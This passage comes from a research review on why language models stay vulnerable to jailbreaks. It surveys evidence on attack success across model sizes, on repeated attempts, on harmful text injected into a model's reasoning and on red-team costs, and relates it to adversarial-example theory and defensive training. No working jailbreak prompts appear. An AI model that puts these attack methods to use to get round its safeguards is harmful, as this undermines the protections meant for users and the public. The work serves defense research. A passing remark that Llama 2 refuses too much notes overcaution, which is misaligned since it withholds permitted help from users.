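Even if capability has no direct effect on resistance (a = 0), resistance will still rise with capability because b × m is positive. To separate the two effects, researchers need models that have had much more or much less safety training than is usual for their capability.

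Panfilov and colleagues left four Llama models out when they calculated the R² of 0.83. These models, three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, resisted attacks much better than expected from their MMLU-Pro scores, even when the attacker was far more capable. The researchers point out that Llama 2 is known for refusing too much and that Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Extra safety training is the most likely explanation for the four models' resistance. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

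The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a much weaker relationship between capability and robustness. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a capability benchmark, with how well they withstood attacks collected in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December talk about the institute's work, that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust.

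These two results don't necessarily conflict. Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from a billion parameters to leading commercial systems, and a wide range of ability makes it easier to detect a relationship between ability and susceptibility. How easily a model can be jailbroken may differ greatly between one that can barely follow a conversation and a leading one, while the difference between two leading models depends mostly on how much their developers invested in defending them. The institute also used a different benchmark and attacks written by people.

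The institute's attempts to break safeguards suggest that this investment can matter a lot. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. For another system, released six months later, they took more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. As of its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

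General capability also improved over those six months, but probably not enough to explain a 40-fold increase in effort. Comparing topics on a single model provides stronger evidence. Davies reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's size and general ability were the same in both cases, and Davies attributes the difference to companies concentrating their defenses on a few kinds of misuse.

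A gap this large is hard to explain as a failure of capability, unless the model recognises biological misuse far better than other harm. It is easier to explain as a failure of generalization, since refusal training on biology doesn't necessarily protect against requests about fraud. But these tests measured whole systems, and some companies have added filters specifically for biological misuse, so the gap between topics may come mainly from the filters.

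### When larger models do worse

Increasing a model's size without enough safety training can make jailbreaks more successful. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five distilled DeepSeek models, which learned from the outputs of a much larger model and have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, by type of attack.

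| Attack | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 34.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 40.0 |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 33.4 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 55.3 |
| Attacking model that revises its prompts (PAIR) | 27.8 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 15.9 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 19.4 |

Optimised strings worked much better on the largest model than on the smallest, though the 14-billion-parameter model was an exception. Attacks by another model became steadily more successful as model size increased, while persuasion showed no clear trend.

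The DeepSeek models answered 34% to 42% of harmful requests without any attack (first row), so they had learned to refuse only some of them. This helps explain why these results differ from those for the Qwen chat models. Several attacks did worse than a direct request, much as shuffled images did against vision-language models that already answered many requests.

The smallest model may also have looked safer because it couldn't always produce a usable harmful answer. That would explain some of the increase from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but less of the increase in GCG's success from 43% to 55% between the 7- and 32-billion models, since the two models' rates for direct requests were nearly the same. Wu and colleagues blame safety training that didn't keep pace with the models' abilities. Their explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only five models and the trend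 was uneven. The results do show that greater capability doesn't protect a model that has learned to refuse too little.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found more clearly that larger size was a disadvantage in models that reason before answering. They asked each model a harmless question, but inserted a harmful question and a short jailbreak into its reasoning, written as though the model had thought of them itself. In each of three families of open models, the smallest model gave the fewest harmful answers. This pattern, in which larger models do worse, is called inverse scaling.

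When Yang and colleagues put nearly the same jailbreak in the user's message instead of the model's reasoning, the trend reversed for the DeepSeek models, and the larger ones resisted better. Whether the larger DeepSeek models are more robust therefore depends on where the attack appears. Harmful requests in training data usually appear in the user's message, so refusal may have generalized poorly to text in the model's own reasoning.

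The larger models failed even though they were better at noticing irrelevant material. In a separate test with ordinary reasoning problems, Yang and colleagues showed the DeepSeek models a line of thought about a different question and asked whether it was relevant. The larger models answered correctly nearly every time, more often than the smaller ones. But when the researchers inserted the opening of an irrelevant thought into the models' own reasoning, the smallest model solved 1.3 times as many problems as the largest.

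The researchers read 30 failures by the largest DeepSeek model on these problems. In 28 of them, the model continued the inserted thought. It often checked its work, but usually only to see whether the current steps were correct, not whether they were about the right question. The model easily recognised irrelevant thoughts when asked, so a general inability to recognise them can't explain these failures. The tendency to continue existing text is a better explanation, as it was for forced openings.

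An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can't write directly into its reasoning. But Yang and colleagues note that a model may read web pages or run code while it reasons, and an attacker could place harmful text there.

### Why more attempts help

Attackers can also succeed by trying again, as the earlier example with 392 attempts showed. But some requests are much easier to get answered than others. If p is a request's chance of being answered on each try, the success rate over a whole set after K independent tries is

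1 − average of (1 − p)ᴷ over all requests.

The table compares two hypothetical models that both answer about 5% of requests on the first attempt. The first has the same chance of answering each request. The second has a 10% chance of answering each request in one half and a 0.1% chance of answering each request in the other half.

| Attempts per request | Equal chance | Unequal chance |
|---|---|---|
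| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

After 100 attempts, the first model has answered nearly every request, while the second has answered nearly all the easy ones and few of the hard ones. Two models with the same score on a single attempt can therefore differ greatly in how many requests they answer when an attacker keeps trying.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) predicts how the share of requests that remain unanswered shrinks as the number of attempts per request, K, grows. If the model is almost certain to refuse some requests, this share falls roughly as a power law, K^(−ν), where ν depends on how common such requests are. Each further reduction then takes many more attempts. If an attack gives even the request the model is most likely to refuse a minimum chance of being answered, the share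 falls much faster, roughly as K^(−ν) × e^(−μK), where μ is larger when that minimum chance is larger.

In one set of experiments, attacks with optimised strings produced the faster pattern in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the slower pattern. The GPT model's greater capability could explain the difference, but it probably also had more safety training.

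*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In tests on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent changed as the number of attempts grew. Biroli argues that the later switch to faster growth could come from the limited set of test requests. In Biroli's model, request difficulty follows a bell curve, and estimates from 100 attempts predicted success rates for up to 10,000 attempts. Developers who assume a fixed power law could misjudge how many attempts their models will withstand.

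Repeated attempts also provide some evidence about recognition. Some attackers resubmit exactly the same prompt, which produces essentially the same activations at the end of the prompt each time. If the model refuses 99 times and answers once, the difference comes from random word choice in its reply, not from a failure to recognise the harm on that attempt. A weak signal of harm might still make that one answer more likely, but better recognition won't stop repeated attempts unless it also makes refusal much more certain.

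### Models and filters in 2026

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with their toolkit would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the cost for those models at more than $14,000.

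All four were flagship models, so general capability doesn't easily explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. The estimates assume an attacker with little expertise, and for some models, expert knowledge led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even the strongest systems weren't immune. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

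These results apply to whole systems, including their filters. Anthropic says that when its filters detect a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. SecurityWeek reports the same for biology requests. A failed attack on Fable 5 may therefore not have tested the model's own refusal training.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's resistance to jailbreaks can differ from that of the full system, which includes filters. OpenAI focused on its filters for that release, partly by adding classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse. The model refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks. OpenAI's tests may be harder than FAR.AI's, but the filters probably contributed a good deal to Sol's strong result in FAR.AI's tests.

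OpenAI then improved the model's own resistance. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the same set, up from 59%. OpenAI credits new training techniques, and its safety overview adds that the improvement extends to longer interactions. Astra is a new generation of model, so greater capability may have contributed. But Sol was already far more capable than the models of 2023, so if capability were the main cause, Sol should have resisted these jailbreaks well too.

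Recent models seem to have become better at resisting fixed disguises in particular, meaning those that don't change in response to the model's replies. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes tests with 7,826 harmful aims and four families of automated attack. Fixed disguises almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised their prompts after each failure.

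Both accounts could explain this result. If the capability account is right, newer models recognise the harm in requests with fixed disguises, but adaptive attacks eventually find disguises that hide it from them. The generalization account is that developers may have trained the models against known disguises, and an adaptive attacker keeps searching until it finds one that the training didn't cover. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure whether the models still recognised the harm in the requests that the adaptive attacks got them to answer.

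## What does the theory of adversarial examples in image recognition add?

A tiny change to an image can make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. It might correctly label a photo of a cat, then label it "guacamole" after every pixel shifts by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call such images adversarial examples and were studying them years before ChatGPT's release. The attacks that search for odd strings of tokens to break language models grew out of that research.

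The theories are useful here because a lack of ordinary ability can't be the cause of adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often reduce a classifier to random guessing even if its accuracy is better than a human's, and calls robustness "orthogonal to performance".

### Robust error

A classifier f makes an ordinary error when its answer for an input x differs from the true label y. Robust error takes the worst case over a set B(x) of allowed changes:

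ordinary error = P[f(x) ≠ y]

robust error = P[some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ y].

For images, B(x) usually contains every image whose pixel values each differ from x's by at most a small amount ε. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly, but for 40 of those 95, some allowed change makes it answer wrongly. Its ordinary error is 5% and its robust error is 45%. Any one attack finds only some of the damaging changes, so the error it produces is a lower bound on the true robust error.

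Adversarial training tries to reduce robust error directly, by training on the most damaging allowed changes it can find.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known classifiers still failed:

- No robust classifier exists for the task.
- A robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much training data.
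- The available data are enough, but finding the classifier takes an impractical amount of computation.
- A practical method exists and nobody has found it yet.

People make few errors when recognising slightly altered images, so a robust classifier probably exists. Models may instead be vulnerable because they lack data or computation. For jailbreaks, a shortage of data would be a failure of generalization, while a shortage of computation would be a problem for the training method even with ideal data.

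### Too few examples

Robustness can take far more training data than ordinary accuracy, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a very simple task. Each input is a list of d numbers, like the pixels of an image. The inputs belong to two classes, which form round clouds centred on opposite points, θ and −θ. The theorem assumes the following:

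- θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 or −1.
- Each coordinate of an input also contains random noise that follows a bell curve. Its standard deviation σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).
- The attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε.

A classifier can estimate θ by reversing the signs of the training examples from the −θ class and then averaging all the examples. To classify a new input, it multiplies each coordinate by the matching coordinate of the estimate and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it assigns the input to the θ class.

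With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, the noise in any one coordinate is five times as large as the signal, but it mostly cancels out over 10,000 coordinates. Even with a single training example, inputs from the θ class score 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

The attacker's changes add up because each one pushes against the sign of the classifier's estimate. With one training example, the estimate is mostly noise and its coordinates have an average size of about 4.07. The attacker can therefore lower the score by 0.25 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 10,200. That is enough to cancel the average score, so the classifier gets about half of the inputs wrong. With four training examples, the average size falls to about 2.15, the attacker can lower the score by only about 5,400, and the robust error is well below 1%.

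In general, when noise dominates the estimate, n examples leave coordinates with an average size of about 0.8σ/√n. The attacker wins if ε times this size exceeds 1, the strength of the signal. The classifier therefore needs more than about

n = 0.64 × ε² × σ²

examples. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy even if σ² grows as fast as √d, and in that case the n needed for robustness grows as ε²√d. For a fixed ε, going from 10,000 dimensions to a million raises √d from 100 to 1,000, so the classifier needs about ten times as many examples.

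Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better, whatever its computing power. Any method needs at least a constant times ε²√d / log d examples. They don't give values for the constants, so the theorem provides only a rate of growth.

A real network showed a similar gap after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. Under attack, it classified nearly all its training images correctly but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new images correctly.

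This is a failure of generalization, but it differs from mismatched generalization. The researchers trained the network on the same type of attack they used to test it, and only the images were new. A language model's task is harder when the type of jailbreak is unfamiliar.

The form of the input also affects how many examples a classifier needs to become robust. If every coordinate of the original input is exactly 1 or −1, the classifier can round each altered value to the nearer of the two before deciding. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar step to networks that read handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and the networks needed far fewer examples. On CIFAR-10 the step made no significant difference. The defense that Broomfield and colleagues tested uses the same idea. It rewrites a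 request in plain English before deciding whether to refuse it, which removes the variation that the model would otherwise have to learn to withstand.

Most of the extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into a part that depends on accuracy and a part that depends on whether answers stay the same under attack. The second part can be measured without labels, because it only requires checking whether an answer changed.

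### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image x, scaled to average zero. Each image has a label y of 1 or −1, and a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

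To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take an ordinary image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier calls it a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on many such images, then test it on ordinary, unaltered ones.

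They chose the new class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as changing every dog to a cat. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a classifier that had learned what people see in those images would have labeled every ordinary dog a cat. The new classifier must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on ordinary images.

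A companion experiment used images edited to keep only the features that a robust classifier relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so vulnerability depends partly on which patterns the data contain.

These classifiers generalize well by the usual standard, which is accuracy on new images from the same source. They fail because several rules fit the data and nothing in training favored the one that people use. The same can happen in refusal training. If most harmful training requests contain alarming words, those words are a useful feature but not a robust one, as Golchin and Wetter showed by removing them. This supports the generalization account and suggests why capability may not help. A more capable learner can find more of these fragile patterns, which raise its score on any test without an attacker.

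Fragile patterns don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had built adversarial examples that don't exploit such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker could then disturb one feature by slightly changing many others. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, though the paper leaves open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks, they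 found that changing superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only the second effect, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes mostly from toy networks.

### Accuracy against robustness

More data wouldn't help if the most accurate rule were fragile. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task where this happens in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). One feature equals the correct label, 1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each of the other d features is nearly useless on its own, because its mean is the label times a small number η and its standard deviation is 1.

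With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features is 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is correct 99.9% of the time, more often than the 95% feature. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change 0.03 to −0.03, making the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the 95% feature, whose values are 1 and −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict affects every classifier for the task. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary error is at most δ, then

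robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. This limit remains even with unlimited data, unlike the problem that Schmidt and colleagues described.

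The trade-off disappears if the strong feature is always right. It is nearly always right for flagrantly harmful requests, because rewording them doesn't change their meaning. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that resisting jailbreaks on such requests must greatly reduce accuracy on harmless ones.

When a request is ambiguous, a user's claim to be a nurse is useful evidence because it is usually true, but an attacker can make the same claim just as easily. Neither broader refusal training nor better understanding removes this conflict, which comes from relying on evidence that the attacker controls.

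In practice, making image classifiers robust still lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss from its own defense and describes such losses as common in adversarial training.

### Whether the network is large enough

Robustness may also require a larger network. Fitting n data points generally takes about n adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d parameters, where d is the dimension of the data. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant: if it is small, a small change to an image can't alter the output much.

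Their argument compares the difficulty of fitting noisy labels with the number of functions a network can represent. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost every input. The probability that one such function happens to fit n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which means that

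L ≥ √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithms.

With d = 10,000 and n parameters, L is at least about 100. Reducing L to about 1 takes 10,000 times as many parameters.

The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow. It also assumes that the network's weights aren't enormous and that smooth functions of the data vary little, a property called isoperimetry. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from numerical predictions to classifiers.

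Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photos, and speculated that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Their estimate relies on a guess that the photos vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters.

This theory gives the most support to blaming a lack of capability, since a network that is too small can't be robust however it is trained. But it concerns whether a network has enough parameters for a smooth rule, and doesn't address whether the network understands harm. Refusal probably isn't limited by the number of parameters. To take invented figures, if refusal training used 100,000 examples that varied in 1,000 independent ways, the same formula would require about 100 million parameters. The smallest Qwen chat model that Howe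 and colleagues attacked has 500 million, though most of a model's parameters are used for other things. The law also gives only a minimum size, so a network can be large enough for a smooth rule and still learn a jagged one.

### Whether training can find a robust rule

Even with enough data and a large enough network, training might not find the robust rule. Bubeck and colleagues first showed that, for a broad class of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. The two-cloud task, for example, has about 2ᵈ candidates, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But checking all the candidates would take time exponential in d.

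They then constructed a task that a simple linear classifier can learn quickly if nobody attacks it. The same data contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, but any method that works only with averages over the data needs an exponential number of steps to find one. Most common training methods work this way, including the gradual weight adjustments used for neural networks.

The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that photos or harmful requests resemble it. But the task shows that a model can fail under attack even when its training examples are broad enough and the model is large enough.

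*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) makes a related argument that applies more directly to language models. It shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no practical filter can catch every harmful prompt or output. It concludes that a system can't leave the thinking to one component and the judgment to another.

### What scaling has achieved

Vision researchers have measured how far scaling helps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million computer-generated images. They then fitted a formula for the error measure that training tries to reduce. With perfect-quality images, it becomes

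loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains however large they get.

They used the formula to choose a better balance of network size and training data. A larger network trained this way classified 73.7% of images correctly under attack, about three percentage points above the previous record. But the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Even reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

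Part of that limit comes from the test. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The team judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable, and some of these clearly showed a different object. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy under attack would also be about 90%. Without the invalid images, the network scored 79.5% and people about 96.5%. Jailbreak tests can have the same flaw when a rewritten request is no longer harmful.

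Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images altered in ways that people can easily see, such as with geometric masks or artistic styles. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so these two figures partly measure the same effect.

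Data quality could matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the altered images it had originally classified correctly. The SigLIP models nearly matched it, but they had trained on about 155 times as much data, which was less carefully selected. By the average trend, that much extra data should have lowered the failure rate by about 7 points.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained networks on images covered by masks. The networks became better at handling masks with new shapes but not new colours. People scored above 93% even with the strongest masks in the human test. Like the networks' training, refusal training can work against one way of disguising a harmful request but not another.

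*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger language models used as classifiers need less adversarial training relative to their pretraining, but that none of them reached the robustness target after training against a weaker attack.

### How far jailbreaks resemble adversarial images

| | Adversarial image | Typical jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Too small to notice | Often a complete rewrite in readable text |
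| Reach | Often made for one image | One template can work on many requests |
| Correct response | Depends on the image | Refusal, however the request is worded |
| If the attack works | A wrong label | A competent answer that the model was trained to withhold |
| Strongest attacks | Found by automatic search | Often written by people |

The last difference in the table comes partly from the input. Pixel values can change smoothly, so a program can calculate which small change will do the most damage. Text consists of separate tokens, which makes such a change much harder to find, as *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* explains.

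Limiting the size of the change is a bigger problem for the theory. Robust error has a clear meaning for images because B(x) is a small, well-defined set. For jailbreaks, B(x) would have to include every text that asks for the same harmful thing, and nobody can list or search them all. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that without such a limit, researchers can't say precisely what a defense has achieved. Harm has no formal definition either, so researchers can't always tell whether an attack worked. The much simpler image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

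Without a limit on the changes, robust error may also be close to 100% for every language model, which would make it useless for comparing them. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. To compare models, researchers need to restrict the changes, for example to translations or strings of a fixed length, or measure how much work an attack takes.

A theory of adversarial examples can accommodate a jailbreak that works on many requests and several models. In the two-cloud task, the proof that robustness takes more data applies the same change to every input in a class. These changes cause any classifier trained on the same examples to misclassify about half of new inputs.

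The most important difference for this question is that a fooled image classifier has failed to recognise what is in the image, while a jailbroken model usually understands the request well enough to answer it competently, and may recognise the harm too. The theories therefore apply best to the part of a system that classifies requests, such as a separate filter or whatever inside the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They don't cover a model that recognises the harm but answers anyway because an agreeable opening has overcome its tendency to refuse.

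Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never give instructions for explosives, whereas an image classifier must still output "guacamole" when the picture shows guacamole. They reply that the same knowledge can appear in many forms, including a series of individually harmless answers. They are also sceptical of defenses that look for harm in a model's activations, because newer attacks defeated similar detectors for adversarial images.

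### Applying the theory to language models

The broader finding about learned shortcuts applies to jailbreaks, because it requires only that training reward a cue that an attacker can change. The square-root growth in data, the n × d parameters and the 90% ceiling all depend on small changes to inputs with fixed labels, so they don't hold for jailbreaks in general.

Where researchers do restrict the attack, the mathematics can give usable predictions. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studied attacks that add a string of tokens to the end of a request. It proved, for a simplified kind of language model, that resisting strings of length M takes training only on strings with a length proportional to √M. The bound on robust error grows with

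√(length in the attack) / (length in training).

Resisting an attack four times as long therefore requires training strings only twice as long. In experiments on real language models, the attack success rate rose with the same ratio. Refusal can evidently generalize well beyond its training examples, at least when the attacks differ from those examples only in length. The result doesn't extend to attacks that use a role-play story or a cipher.

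*RAPO* (2026) uses a simple model of a readable jailbreak. It treats the prompt as the average of one harmful goal and k harmless additions, such as a role-play setting or a block of code. If the goal alone would produce a safety score of δ and the additions contribute nothing, the score of the whole prompt is

δ / (k + 1).

Suppose δ = 1 and the model refuses when the score is above 0.3. It refuses with one or two harmless additions, which give scores of 0.50 and 0.33, and answers with three, which give 0.25. The harm signal remains but is too weak to trigger refusal. This would fit the partial drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured. It would also mean that a model could fail even if it has the concept of harm and can read the request. However, the dilution is an assumption here, and a real network can give one alarming phrase much more weight than the text around it.

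*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) challenges the generalization account most directly. Angell, Brinkmann and He compared 20 open models from three families and found that a jailbreak's success on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit safety training that fails to generalize, but also reveal a deeper flaw in how models represent text.

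The result resembles what Ilyas and colleagues found for images, where attacks transferred more often between networks that learned similar fragile features. But the comparison also suggests another explanation. Two models that represent ordinary text alike would probably learn similar shortcuts from similar refusal examples, so the same jailbreaks would work on both. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give copies of one pretrained model different refusal training and test whether the same jailbreaks still work on all of them.

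## Which kinds of training reduce jailbreaks, and what does that say about the cause?

Researchers have trained models to resist jailbreaks in several ways, and the results are evidence about why models are susceptible. If a method makes jailbreaks rarer without adding knowledge or ability, the model probably already had what it needed to resist them, which supports the generalization account. The capability account is supported if a method works by making the model better at inferring what a user wants.

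Neither result proves what causes jailbreaks, because training can reduce them without fixing the cause. The invented model from earlier answers 58 of 100 disguised requests, including 40 that it recognises as harmful. If training makes it refuse nine in ten messages that use the disguise, it will answer only about ten of the 100, but it will be no better at recognising harm or acting on what it recognises. It will also refuse harmless messages in the same disguise.

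How much a success should count depends on how likely it was under each account:

new odds = old odds × P(remedy works | generalization account) / P(remedy works | capability account).

If those probabilities are 90% and 60%, a success moves even odds only to 3 to 2. A success is stronger evidence if the training also works against new types of attack, without making the model less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests, because fewer shortcuts could produce that result.

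### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a disguised request as it answers the plain one. In the older version, researchers record the model's refusal of the plain request and train it to repeat that refusal when it gets the disguised one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, from May 2026, has the model learn from its own replies instead. A "student" copy gets the disguised request and writes a reply. A frozen "teacher" copy gets the plain request, and the training compares how likely each copy finds every token of the student's reply:

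δ = log P(token | student, disguised request) − log P(token | teacher, plain request).

Suppose the student gives an agreeable opening word a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 0.1%. Then δ, the natural log of the student's probability divided by the teacher's, is 6.7. If the student gives a word of refusal 10% and the teacher gives it 99%, δ is −2.3. Training lowers the average δ, so it moves the student towards refusing.

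The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests and role-play versions of them. They trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests the attacker got answered and the models' percentage scores on three tests of ability.

| Model and training | Attack success | Science | Maths | Following instructions |
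|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 95.0 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Older method | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| New method | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 100.0 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Older method | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| New method | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, original | 94.0 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| Older method | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| New method | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

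The fall in attack success favors the generalization account. The teacher is the same model as the student, so it can't supply facts about fraud or weapons that the student lacks. It can only pass on how the model already responds to the plain request.

Ability did not stay fixed, despite the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in maths. The older method's perfect defense of gpt-oss-20b means little, because that model could barely answer anything afterwards. Qwen3-4B provides the clearest evidence, since its science and maths scores held up, but it lost 16 points on following instructions. All three models became worse at following instructions, which might make them harder to jailbreak. That would fit the competing objectives account as well as the generalization account.

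The defense held against an attacker that adapted, but the test covered only one family of disguises. The training examples and the attacker's starting examples were all role-play and invented scenarios, and the researchers didn't try ciphers or optimised strings. Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training carried over mainly to similar attacks, so the defense may not work against those other types.

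The experiment also can't show why the model originally failed. The training would improve a model that already recognized the harmful request behind the story but answered anyway, and it might also improve a model that learned to recognize requests disguised this way only during training.

### Tying recognition to refusal

*HARC*, from July 2026, works directly on the internal signals. Before training, the researchers measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in two open models under attack. Besides the persona and code attacks described earlier, they tested jailbreaks that another model wrote by repeatedly rewording a request. As the target processed these prompts, its harmfulness signal fell and its refusal signal rose, yet it answered, so a refusal signal at that stage evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

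The harm signal came back once the model was writing its answer, strongly for the persona and reworded attacks and more weakly for code. The researchers built the direction for replies by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a harmful answer should score high on it. The signal also came back only after the model had started to comply.

The training method measures how closely the activations align with each direction (p_harm and p_ref, both cosine similarities) and penalises a harmful request by

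max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

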